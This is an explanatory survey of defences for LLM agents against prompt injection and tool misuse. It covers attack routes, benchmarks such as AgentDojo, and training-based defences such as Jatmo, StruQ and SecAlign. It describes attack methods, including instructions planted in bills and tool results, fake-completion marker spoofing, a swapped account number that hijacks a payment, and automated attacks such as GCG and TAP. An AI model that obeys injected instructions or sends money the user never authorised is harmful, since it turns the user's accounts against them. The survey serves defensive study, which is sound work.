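# Defences for single-agent LLM systems against prompt injection and tool misuse

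## How an agent is attacked through what it reads

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or sending a payment. The model reads its context, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it has finished the task. Much of the text it reads, including web pages, emails, product reviews and invoices, comes from strangers. The same model that reads this text also decides what to do next, so a stranger who writes an instruction into it can sometimes get the agent to carry it out with the user's accounts and permissions.

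Researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks on an agent through what it reads. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on agent security and found that prompt injection and tool-use hijacking still dominate the field.

### The loop and its single channel

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the agent's loop into six steps. First, the agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. Second, it may fetch documents from a database. Third, it may write out some reasoning. Fourth, the model generates a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the values it needs (its arguments). Fifth, the software around the model executes the call. Sixth, the result goes into the context, the running text that the model reads at every turn, and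 the loop starts again from the second step.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, describe an agent's tool calls as a recursion. The first call is t₀ = A(q), where A is the agent and q is the user's request. Every later call is tᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁), where oᵢ₋₁ is the result of the previous call. A remembers earlier turns, so q still influences later calls. The user writes only the input to the first call. From t₁ onwards, the agent's behaviour depends partly on text that tools return, which anyone may have written.

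This matters more because the model receives instructions and data together, with the system prompt, the request and the tool results in one sequence and markers between them. SQL injection, a much older attack, also exploits the mixing of instructions and data. Programs use SQL to query databases. A poorly written web application builds a query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a surname, into a command. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then some SQL, the quotation mark ends the surname early and the database executes the rest. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the application sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately, so the command is fixed before any data arrives.

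An LLM has no separate slot for data. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write the input of a simple LLM application as s ⊕ x, where s is the instruction, x is the data and ⊕ joins two strings. A developer can put markers around x, and training can teach a model to respect them, but the markers are more text in the same sequence and no parser enforces them. Agents also have a problem that a database storing surnames does not, because their data may contain commands they need to follow, as when people ask them to follow a setup guide or act on an email. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, and they found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook them.

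### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an instruction its developer or user did not give. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who asks an LLM application whether an applicant has three years of experience with a programming library. The applicant adds a line to the résumé, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that tells the model to answer yes. In their formal version, the attacker can change the data x but not the instruction s, and the attack succeeds if the application performs the attacker's task instead of the user's.

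In a direct prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in the user's message, while in an indirect one it arrives in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The résumé is an indirect case that causes only one wrong answer. In an agent, injected text can also affect which tool the model selects, which arguments it supplies and how it interprets earlier results (*The Claws in Plain Sight*, 2026).

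In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and tries to get the model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. Indirect injection involves a trusted developer, a trusted user and an untrusted source of data, although the wording of the two attacks can look alike. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against indirect injection, because the attacker's request can be ordinary. For example, a banking agent is supposed to send money to account numbers, and an injected request for a transfer is an attack only because the user never asked for it.

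Direct injection falls between the two. If the user types the text to override the developer's instructions, many people would call that a jailbreak. If the user is honest, the attacker needs a way to insert text into the user's message. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, suggest that the attacker could use an outside service that writes prompts for the user, or intercept the message on its way to the model.

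### The routes in

Attackers can steer an agent through at least six kinds of text:

- User input: the attacker's words are in the user's own message, for instance because the user pasted them from somewhere.
- Tool results and web content: the agent opens an email, page, file or database record that an outsider wrote or edited.
- Tool descriptions: agents choose tools by reading descriptions that the tool's server supplies, and a malicious server can change them, as *Causality Laundering* (2026) sets out.
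- Skill files: these are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, so whoever can edit the file can instruct the agent.
- Memory: the attacker gets a false record into the agent's stored notes or past plans, and the agent retrieves it during a later task.
- Tool arguments: the tool and the credentials are genuine and the attacker influences only the values that the agent passes, a failure that *SOK* (2026) terms argument injection.

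The last route has a variant in which the tool itself is hostile. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a malicious tool declares a parameter it does not need, and the agent leaks information by filling it in.

Defence papers mostly focus on attacks that arrive through tool results. Ji and colleagues, following several earlier papers, treat everything else the agent can access as trustworthy, including its memory and the tool descriptions. This is a reasonable way to simplify a hard problem, but a defence with excellent results may never have been tested against a poisoned memory. Attack success also varies by route. Across the thirteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024, direct injection succeeded in 73 percent of cases on average, indirect injection in 28 percent and memory poisoning in 8 percent.

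### Misuse with no attacker

An agent can also do damage without being attacked. Tool misuse is any tool call that the user did not want or that a policy (an explicit rule about allowed actions or data flows) forbids, whether or not an injection caused it. Examples include paying the same invoice twice and deleting the wrong file because the request was vague. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024), GPT-4o completed 69 percent of ordinary tasks when there was no attack. Many of the failures were probably harmless, such as a task left undone, and later models do better, but any model will still make some tool calls that the user did not want.

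When an agent makes a mistake without being attacked, a filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions has nothing to find. A check on the action itself may still catch a mistake such as a second payment of the same invoice, because the payment is wrong whatever caused it.

### The December bill

One task from AgentDojo's banking suite shows most of the difficulties. The user writes: "Can you please pay the bill 'bill-december-2023.txt' for me?" The agent's tools include read_file and send_money. In a normal run, it calls read_file, finds an amount and an account number in the bill, passes both to send_money and reports back. Now suppose an attacker has written part of the file.

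In one outcome, the agent pays the bill and also sends money to an unrelated account. AgentDojo's attacker goals for banking are of this sort. One goal listed in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* (the version maintained in the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests) is to make a transaction to a given account that reveals which music service the user subscribes to. Removing the tools that the task doesn't require would not prevent this, since paying a bill requires send_money. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17 percent of their cases, the tools for the user's task also suffice for the attack. The extra payment is still visible, however, because the user asked for one payment and the agent is about to make two.

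In the other outcome, the agent makes exactly one payment, with the right tool and perhaps for the right amount, but to the attacker's account. This is parameter hijacking, in which the agent calls the right tool with an argument chosen by the attacker. *CounterSteer* (2026) also separates "tool hijack" from "parameter manipulation", and ranks tool hijack as more severe. However, the wrong recipient is harder to defend against, because the user never named a recipient and the agent had to take the account number from the file. A rule against taking arguments from untrusted text would block the honest payment as well as the fraudulent one. The attacker may not even need an instruction, because a false account number in the right place is enough. The attack is then close to ordinary invoice fraud, which also deceives human clerks.

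A defence here needs a fact from outside the file. In a parallel case in *FORK* (2026), which has such a fact, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent. The real notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200, and the attacker adds a notice giving a rent of 1,450 and a new account. The standing payment already holds the landlord's account number and the user has authorised no change to it, so a check can compare that number with the one in the attacker's notice. For a first payment to a new supplier, there is no number to check against unless the user or the bank keeps a list of approved payees. Ji and colleagues list loose control over tool arguments among the six root causes they identified for defence failures.

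### Where a defence can act

Developers can intervene in four places. They can train the model to ignore instructions inside data, as StruQ does. They can mark incoming text as data or remove suspicious passages before the model reads them. They can inspect tool calls before the software executes them. Or they can design the system so that text from outside cannot determine which tools run, as CaMeL does. A guardrail is a component outside the agent's model that inspects inputs or actions and can block them.

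Four defences can help against a planted instruction to make an extra payment. The trained model may ignore the instruction, a filter may delete it, a check may refuse the second transfer, and a system that fixed its plan before opening the file has no second transfer in the plan. All four are less effective when the attack changes the recipient of the intended payment, because the plan and the tool are both correct and the text may contain nothing that looks like a command.

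### Measures and benchmarks

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is how well the system does its legitimate work, usually measured as the share of tasks it completes when nobody attacks. Some papers also report utility under attack, which is the share it completes with injected text present. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate actions or inputs that a defence wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 percent, a defence would raise about three false alarms a day for an agent that reads 300 harmless tool results daily.

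A low attack success rate alone does not show that a model is robust. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, indirect injection succeeded against Mixtral-8x7B in under 5 percent of cases, but the model also completed none of the tasks without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, presumably because a weak model also fails at the attacker's task. That pattern has not always held. On AgentDojo's leaderboard, as reproduced by Inspect Evals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 completed 89 percent of tasks with an attack success rate of 7 percent, while GPT-4o completed 69 percent with an attack success rate of 48 percent.

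The success rate also depends on the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings of the same goals on GPT-4o. Three succeeded in fewer than 6 percent of cases, and the fourth in about half. All four are static attacks, texts fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder and more informative test. The rate also varies with the software that runs the test. When Inspect Evals ran the same kind of attack on GPT-4o in its own implementation, the rate was 31 percent instead of 48.

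Three benchmarks supply most of the figures in this field.

AgentDojo tests an agent in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking environments, with the attacker's text placed where an outsider could plausibly write. It began with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment, such as the list of transactions, to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

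*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases, some aimed at direct harm and others at stealing private data. In each case, the agent receives one ready-made tool result containing the attacker's instruction, and the attack counts as successful if the agent's next calls carry it out.

Agent Security Bench covers ten scenarios, such as finance and e-commerce, and includes 400 attack tools. Its attacks come through the user's message, tool results, memory and the system prompt. It counts an attack as successful when the agent uses the attacker's tools.

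Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) examined all three benchmarks in *Indirect Prompt Injections* and found faults that affect how to read their scores. InjecAgent cannot measure utility because its tool calls are fixed in advance, so a defence that stops the agent from doing its ordinary work can still get a perfect score. Agent Security Bench counts any call to one of its attack tools as a successful attack, even though several of those tools do something harmless. Both benchmarks also look for a call to a tool that the attacker chose, so neither would detect the December bill being paid to the wrong account through the right tool. AgentDojo could detect this because it checks the final state, but the banking goal quoted earlier is a separate transfer, which is easier to spot.

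## Jatmo: a model trained for one task only

Jatmo protects an application by replacing the model inside it. In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) trace prompt injection to two causes: instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and the model has learned to act on instructions wherever they appear in its input. The second cause comes from instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow instructions. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with a second question, as if the first came from a list.

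Piet and colleagues therefore take a base model and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to do one task, such as summarising product reviews. Since the model has not been trained to follow instructions, it should treat everything it receives as material for that task. If a review contains the line "ignore the other reviews", the model should treat that line as part of the text to summarise.

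### The pipeline

An ordinary LLM application computes M(P + D), where M is an instruction-tuned model, P is the developer's prompt and D is the data. P is fixed in the application's source code, while D is different each time. Jatmo replaces this with F(D), where F is a model that performs only the task described in P. The prompt is no longer part of the input, so an attacker has no prompt to extract.

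The developer builds F in three steps:

1. Collect a set of typical inputs Dᵢ, for instance a few hundred groups of reviews.
2. Send each input with the prompt to an instruction-tuned model, the teacher, and keep its answers Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ).
3. Fine-tune the base model on the pairs of Dᵢ and Rᵢ, without the prompt, so that F(Dᵢ) = Rᵢ.

The teacher is as easy to attack as any other instruction-tuned model, so using it is safe only because the training inputs are clean. If one contained a planted instruction, the teacher might follow it, and F would learn from the result. A developer who gathers reviews from a public website therefore has to check them first. If a dataset already includes correct answers, the developer can train on those instead of using the teacher.

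When a task has no existing inputs to train on, Jatmo uses GPT-4 to write them. GPT-4 first writes ten sample inputs from the task description, guided by a real example if the developer has one. It then writes hundreds more, each time imitating one of the ten samples, picked at random. Finally, it puts all the inputs into the same format, because some sets of generated reviews, for example, include star ratings or headings and others don't. The teacher then answers the inputs, and training continues as before.

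Piet and colleagues tried this on translation and three summarising tasks. With one real example and 800 synthetic ones, the models reached 96 percent of the teacher's quality on real data. Without any real example, the models for translation and review summaries did about as well, but those for the other two tasks did worse. The news articles GPT-4 invented, for example, differed from real ones in length, style and layout. The synthetic inputs were also less varied than real ones, and a model needed about twice as many of them to perform equally well.

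### Results on seven tasks

The main evaluation used real inputs. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the teacher, and the base model was OpenAI's davinci-002, fine-tuned on at most 400 examples per task. A hundred examples were enough for news summaries, and ten for product reviews.

Piet and colleagues attacked each task with thirteen injected texts. Ten came from HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking language models, and the researchers wrote the other three specifically for each task. They put each text at the start of the input, at a random point in the middle and at the end, which gives 39 attacked versions of every test input. The texts instructed the model to output "HACKED", and an attack counted as successful only if the output was that word alone. For each position, the researchers took the success rate of the most effective text. The table gives the lowest and highest of these rates for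 GPT-3.5-Turbo on each task and the highest for Jatmo, in percent.

| Task | Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo, lowest to highest | Attacks on Jatmo, highest | Quality lost with Jatmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review summarisation | 93 to 100 | 2 (at the end) | none |
| News summarisation | 71 to 100 | 1 (at the start) | none |
| Code summarisation | 12 to 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Translation | 52 to 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentiment analysis | 89 to 100 | 0 | 2 |
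| Sentence similarity | 99 to 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Toxicity detection | 84 to 89 | 0 | none |

On average, the best attacks succeeded in 87 percent of cases against GPT-3.5-Turbo and in less than 0.5 percent against Jatmo. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, text injected in the middle of the input succeeded in 67 percent of cases on average, compared with 97 percent at the start or end. The loss of quality was small, though GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the summaries and translations, and it may score a model trained to imitate it too highly.

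Piet and colleagues also give a much lower figure of two successes in 23,400 injected inputs, or about 0.009 percent. Both figures are mostly based on the same successes, but the lower one counts every injected input, including the many that carried a weaker text. Each task had 100 test inputs, so the two successes for injections at the end of the review task's inputs appear in the table as 2 percent. Jatmo's rates for the most effective texts average about 0.15 percent over all tasks and positions. The figure of less than 0.5 percent is the better guide because an attacker can choose the strongest text.

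The total of 23,400 seems to be out of date. Each task has 3,900 attacked inputs (39 versions of 100 inputs), so that total would cover six tasks. The first version of *Jatmo* (2023), which came out ten days before the revised one, covered six tasks, so the total probably dates from then. The 1 percent for news summaries would also mean a third successful attack, which the text of the paper does not mention. These discrepancies are small, and Jatmo's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo is very large either way.

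A bigger concern is the choice of attacks. Piet and colleagues picked the ten competition texts because they worked well against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The texts were static, and nobody had adapted them to a model that had never learned to follow instructions. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that the strict definition of success also misses partial successes. When they read the news-summary outputs, they found four more cases in 3,900 where the model wrote "HACKED" along with a summary or some nonsense.

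### Whether base models ignore instructions

Later work suggests that the premise behind Jatmo is too strong. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on one narrow task each, then gave them ordinary requests of other kinds. Another LLM compared each model's answers with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality. The base model Llama-2-7B won 2.4 percent. It won 22.9 percent after training only on poems, and 23.7 percent after training only on school maths problems. When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry model gave a reasonable answer in prose.

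The models had apparently learned the link between requests and answers from their original training text, and narrow fine-tuning was enough to bring it out. Llama's developers may have mixed instruction data into that text, but Hewitt and colleagues got similar results with OLMo-7B, whose developers did not deliberately include any. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered nearly every request with another chess game.

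If fine-tuned base models can follow instructions, Jatmo's resistance needs another explanation, and Hewitt and colleagues offer a possible one. Their maths model kept to its trained behaviour when a request resembled a maths problem and behaved more like a general assistant when it didn't. Jatmo may likewise keep to its task when given ten reviews with a hostile sentence in one of them, because the input still looks mostly like reviews. The injection that succeeded against Jatmo in the review task was considerably longer than the rest of the input, which fits this explanation, although two successes are too few to confirm it. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a narrowly trained model as thoroughly as they would a general chatbot.

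### The 2025 re-evaluation

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested Jatmo on other base models and with a more systematic attack. They had GPT-3.5 summarise Amazon reviews of beauty products in groups of three, which gave 1,500 training pairs. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2-7B and Qwen 1.5-0.5B, and also report results for the larger Qwen 1.5-4B. To save computing power, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned the already instruction-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same data.

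An automated framework produced the attacks by generating and recombining many variants of an injected text. The attacks tried to make the model either add a particular word to its summary or give the current date, with 72 injected texts for each goal. The average success rates were 9.7 percent for Qwen 1.5-0.5B, 11.1 percent for LLaMA 2-7B, 25 percent for Qwen 1.5-4B and 100 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

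These rates are far above the original ones, but the two studies defined success differently. Suri and McCrae counted a summary with the extra word at the end, while Piet and colleagues required an output with nothing else in it. The looser standard probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Piet and colleagues found few partial successes when they looked for them. Suri and McCrae attribute the remaining vulnerability to the models' original training on web pages, where tutorials and answers to programming questions are full of commands and their results. Some of the successful texts looked little like product reviews, which again fits what Hewitt and colleagues found.

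Piet and colleagues expected that narrow fine-tuning would not protect a model that already follows instructions, and it gave GPT-3.5-Turbo no protection. But GPT-3.5-Turbo is also much more capable than the other three models, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from starting with a base model. An instruction-tuned LLaMA 2-7B with the same fine-tuning would have been a better comparison.

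Suri and McCrae also conclude that better summarisers are easier to attack. Qwen 1.5-4B, the most vulnerable of the three Jatmo models, produced the summaries closest to the references. But three models are weak evidence for a general rule, and the original Jatmo models matched their teacher's quality to within 2 percent while resisting nearly every attack.

Neither study tested the attack a dishonest seller would most likely want. "HACKED" and today's date are obviously out of place in a summary of reviews. Piet and colleagues give the example of a competitor who gets the summary to call the product terrible, but they did not test it. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker wants an answer that looks legitimate but contains an error or something harmful. With three attempts per case, the success rate against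 Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was 3.2 percent for conventional targets and 36.7 percent for plausible but incorrect answers. The paper did not test Jatmo, and Jatmo's near-zero result on "HACKED" is little evidence of how it would do against these attacks.

### Where Jatmo fits

Jatmo suits an application that runs the same prompt many times on changing data, such as a shop that summarises the reviews of each product. Running F takes no longer than running an ordinary model, and since F does only one task, a smaller and cheaper model is often enough. Jatmo can also protect an application that only writes summaries and takes no actions. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that rules about which actions a model may take are no use in such an application.

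Jatmo requires the developer to fine-tune a separate model for each prompt in advance, and to train again whenever a prompt changes in substance. The developer also needs a suitable base model, and Piet and colleagues were already worried in 2023 that LLM providers were moving towards offering only instruction-tuned models.

An open-ended agent can't work this way. Its user writes a new request each time, so there is no fixed P to train on. It also has to choose among tools and sometimes follow directions in a document, which requires the general instruction-following ability that Jatmo deliberately leaves out. Some of the same researchers later developed a general-purpose successor, *StruQ*, which Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) describe as hardening a single model for use on any task.

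In the December bill example, Jatmo could extract the payment details. A developer could choose "extract the account number and the amount due" as the prompt and train F on a few hundred bills. In AgentDojo's version of the task, whose code *PEAR* (2025) reproduces, the correct result is a payment of 98.70 to the payee's account, and F could supply both values. If an attacker added a request for a second payment to the file, F would probably ignore it, and it couldn't make the payment anyway because it has no tools.

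But F could not act on the user's request to pay the bill, because it never receives that request. Another component has to read the request, choose the file and call send_money. If that component is ordinary code, the developer has built a bill-paying pipeline, which may be all the user needs but is not an agent. If it is an instruction-following model, it needs its own defence against injections in the text it reads. A narrow model like F could still serve in a larger design as the quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

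F also wouldn't stop a false account number written as plain data. It is trained to copy the number on the bill, so it would pass on the attacker's number. Checking that the output has the format of an account number wouldn't help, because the attacker's account has a valid number too. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which judges an agent's actions, gives an example of a legitimate payment in which the account number and amount on an electricity bill go straight into send_money. The judge should allow the payment because the user asked for it, the values match the bill and the file contains no commands. All three conditions would still hold if someone had changed the account number on the bill.

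## Training a general model to separate instructions from data

Jatmo's models lack the general ability to follow instructions, which a developer needs to use one model for many tasks. StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, instead teaches a model which part of its input may contain instructions. Its design is based on the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection. The application supplies the prompt and the data as two separate inputs, which together form a "structured query". Ordinary code, called the front-end, combines the two in a fixed format, and a specially trained model answers. The protection is partial because the model still reads a single sequence of text and has to learn to respect the boundary between prompt and data.

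### Markers that an attacker cannot type

The format of Alpaca, an early open instruction-tuned model, marks each part of the text with three hash marks and the word "instruction", "input" or "response". Anyone can type those characters, so an attacker can add a fake answer to the real prompt, followed by what looks like a new instruction. This fake-completion attack was the strongest hand-written attack that Chen and colleagues tried on ordinary models. It resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a quotation mark to end a surname early.

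StruQ replaces Alpaca's markers with five reserved tokens: one for the hash marks, one for the colon and one for each of the three words. Only the front-end can put these tokens into the input. It deletes every string in the data that the model would read as a reserved token before adding the data to the input. Deleting a marker joins the characters on either side of it, which may form another marker, so the front-end repeats the deletion until a pass changes nothing. It also deletes double hash marks, because Alpaca's old marker still had some effect on the trained model.

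A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A new token has no trained embedding, so Chen and colleagues started each reserved token with the embedding of the ordinary text it replaces. They found that random starting values made the model's answers much worse.

Chen and colleagues also tested how much the reserved tokens contribute, by replacing some or all of them with the typed markers while keeping the filter and the training. Fake-completion attacks succeeded in at most 1 percent of cases with every combination. Answer quality varied more, and was best when all the markers were reserved tokens. So in these tests the filter and the training stopped nearly all the attacks, and the reserved tokens mostly improved the answers. They still expect the reserved tokens to be useful against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

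### One training sample in three forms

Chen and colleagues fine-tune a base model on a standard instruction-tuning dataset, in which each sample has a prompt, usually some data, and the desired response. They leave half of the samples clean to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and add an attack to the data in the other half. Samples in that second half that have no data also stay clean, so fewer than 50 percent of all samples contain an attack.

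Suppose that one sample has the prompt "Is this email trying to sell me something? Answer yes or no." The data is an email asking Jim for a minute to talk about a company's solutions, and the desired response is "yes". Another sample in the dataset asks whether dinosaurs exist. The email sample can enter the training set in one of three forms:

- Clean (50 percent of samples): the model receives the prompt and the email.
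- Plain injection (25 percent): the question about dinosaurs follows the email, inside the data.
- Fake completion (25 percent): the data contains the email, a fake response marker, the answer "no", a fake instruction marker and then the question about dinosaurs.

The target response is "yes" in all three forms. Training makes this response more likely and never rewards the model for discussing dinosaurs. The fake answer has to differ from the real one, because otherwise the input would contain the right answer and the model would learn to copy from it.

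The injected question is deliberately benign. The question about dinosaurs comes from another training sample, where it is in the prompt and the model has to answer it. The model therefore can't learn to recognise the question as hostile and has to go by its position. BIPIA, a contemporary defence named after a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, trained on injections that differed in kind from the real prompts. Chen and colleagues suspect that its model partly learned to ignore that kind of instruction. In their tests, a simple attack telling the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded against BIPIA in 54 percent of cases on StruQ's test set, compared with 5 percent on BIPIA's own.

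Training on both kinds of attacked sample worked better than training on either alone. In a test without the reserved tokens or the filter, the best of six hand-written attacks succeeded in 41 percent of cases against an undefended Llama-7B. Training with plain injections alone reduced the success rate to 16 percent, training with fake completions alone to 3 percent, and training with both to zero.

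### StruQ's results

Chen and colleagues trained two open base models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and attacked them on 208 test samples that contain data. In most of the tests, the injected text was an instruction to print "Hacked". They put it at the end of the data, where attacks usually work best, and checked by hand whether the model had obeyed. They measured utility with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. All figures in the table are percentages.

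| | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written attack | 96 | 1 | 96 | 2 |
| Tree-of-Attacks with Pruning | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 67.2 | 67.6 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

The standard error of AlpacaEval is 0.7 points, so the gain for Llama is noise and the small loss for Mistral is borderline. Chen and colleagues also attacked their own front-end with imitations of its markers, which succeeded against StruQ in at most 1 percent of cases.

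The two named attacks in the table are automated. Tree-of-Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has another LLM write and revise the injected text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the target model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. Both take over a hundred times as much computing power as the hand-written attacks, and GCG also needs the weights, which outsiders don't have for a commercial model. Against models with open weights, GCG still succeeded more than half of the time.

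Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how automated attacks adapt to each prompt. In 68 percent of the TAP attacks, the injected text was closely related in meaning to the real instruction. StruQ's training used only injections taken at random from other samples, such as the question about dinosaurs. This could matter for an agent even without an automated attack, since a payment request hidden in a bill is also closely related to the user's task.

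These tests measured only the text that the model wrote, and none involved a tool call. Chen and colleagues designed StruQ for applications whose code calls an LLM. They excluded open-ended chatbots because people are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are data. An agent's software could mark the data, since it knows which text came from a tool, but StruQ's evaluation does not show how the model would then choose its next action.

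### SecAlign: the wrong answer as part of the training

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace StruQ's weakness to its training objective. A training objective, or loss, is a number that training tries to make small. StruQ's loss for one sample is

L = −log p(y_w | x)

where x is the attacked input, y_w is the answer to the real prompt, and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss falls as "yes" becomes more likely in the email example. The wrong answer, y_l, which responds to the question about dinosaurs, does not appear in the formula. In a classifier that chooses between two labels, raising the probability of one necessarily lowers the other. But an LLM with a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vᴸ different answers of length L. Making one of them more likely may take the probability from any of the others and leave the wrong answer still fairly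 likely.

A simple remedy would be to subtract the wrong answer's log probability from the right one's and train the model to widen the gap. Earlier research had found that this tends to produce incoherent text. SecAlign instead uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers commonly use to train models on people's preferences between two answers. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

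Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training began. The first ratio measures how much more likely the right answer has become, and the second measures the same for the wrong answer. The factor β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, scales the difference, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The comparison with the frozen copy limits how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour.

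At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the right answer and divides that of the wrong answer by a thousand, the loss falls to about 0.38, mostly because the wrong answer has become less likely. StruQ's loss would reflect only the doubling. On Llama-7B, Chen and colleagues found that StruQ lowered the average log probability of the wrong answers to −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the right answers less likely.

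The wrong answer to the email prompt is the desired response from the dinosaur sample, so a program can build the whole dataset by joining strings. Plain injections make up 90 percent of the samples, and fake completions make up the rest. SecAlign can start from a model that already follows instructions, while StruQ needs a base model. SecAlign trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

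The hand-written attacks never made any of the five models print the fixed word. Against Llama3-8B-Instruct, the best of three automated attacks succeeded in 97 percent of cases without a defence, 45 percent with StruQ and 8 percent with SecAlign. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89, 27 and 1 percent. SecAlign did not lower either model's AlpacaEval score, whereas StruQ lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's by about 4.5 points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SecAlign lowered the scores of two other models by 2 to 3 points.

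The results are more mixed on SEP, a benchmark with about 9,100 samples, each with a different injected task. A hand-written attack at the start of the data succeeded against Llama3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign in 11 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent without a defence. The rate was 6.5 percent when the attack was at the end of the data, where SecAlign's training had put every injection. Attacks succeeded against StruQ in about 2 percent of cases or less, but mainly because the model often failed to answer the real prompt too. GPT-4 preferred the StruQ model's answers to the undefended model's in only 19 percent of comparisons, compared with 47 percent for SecAlign. A score of 50 percent would mean equal quality.

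Training a model to ignore instructions in data might also make it mishandle data that contains them. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking Llama3-8B-Instruct, with and without SecAlign training, to rewrite sentences that were themselves commands. They checked 50 answers by hand. The undefended model had rewritten the sentence in 16 percent of cases, and the SecAlign model in 52 percent. The training therefore helped, but the model still got nearly half of the sentences wrong.

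### Trained tokens with unchanged weights

StruQ and SecAlign change the model's weights, so a developer who wants to switch the defence on and off has to keep two versions of the model available. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) presents a defence that leaves the model's existing weights unchanged. The model's provider adds a few special tokens to the vocabulary and trains only their embeddings, to make the model as resistant as possible to injected instructions. The developer includes these tokens in the input only when security matters.

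The tokens work like a warning written in the prompt, but training can give them embeddings that no existing word has. Attacks succeeded between two and about ten times less often with DefensiveTokens than with written reminders, and the tokens were about as robust as StruQ and SecAlign. The paper reports a trivial loss of utility on AlpacaEval2, a later version of AlpacaEval, but does not establish the effect on other tasks, which is one reason to let developers leave the tokens out. The tokens protect only against injections in outside data, not against a hostile user.

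### Several levels of trust

StruQ separates two kinds of text, but an agent usually has at least three: the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the results of its tools. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares an LLM with an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges, so a stranger's code can do anything the owner can. Operating systems solve this with privilege levels, and the paper proposes similar levels for LLMs. The system prompt ranks above the user's message, which ranks above tool results, and when two instructions conflict, the model should obey the one with the higher rank.

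According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Unlike SecAlign, OpenAI's method did not use responses to injected instructions as examples of what to avoid.

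The rule is easy to apply when a web page contains an instruction to abandon the user's request. It is harder when a bill includes a request for a second payment, because the agent could make both payments and still do what the user asked. The training examples determine whether the model treats this as a conflict. A rule against obeying any instruction in the data avoids the question, but it also excludes legitimate instructions.

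OpenAI used the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues tested the model in *SecAlign*, and a simple hand-written attack succeeded in 1 percent of cases. They could not run automated attacks that need the model's weights, and GPT-4o mini is very different from the models they trained, so the test is weak evidence of which method is better.

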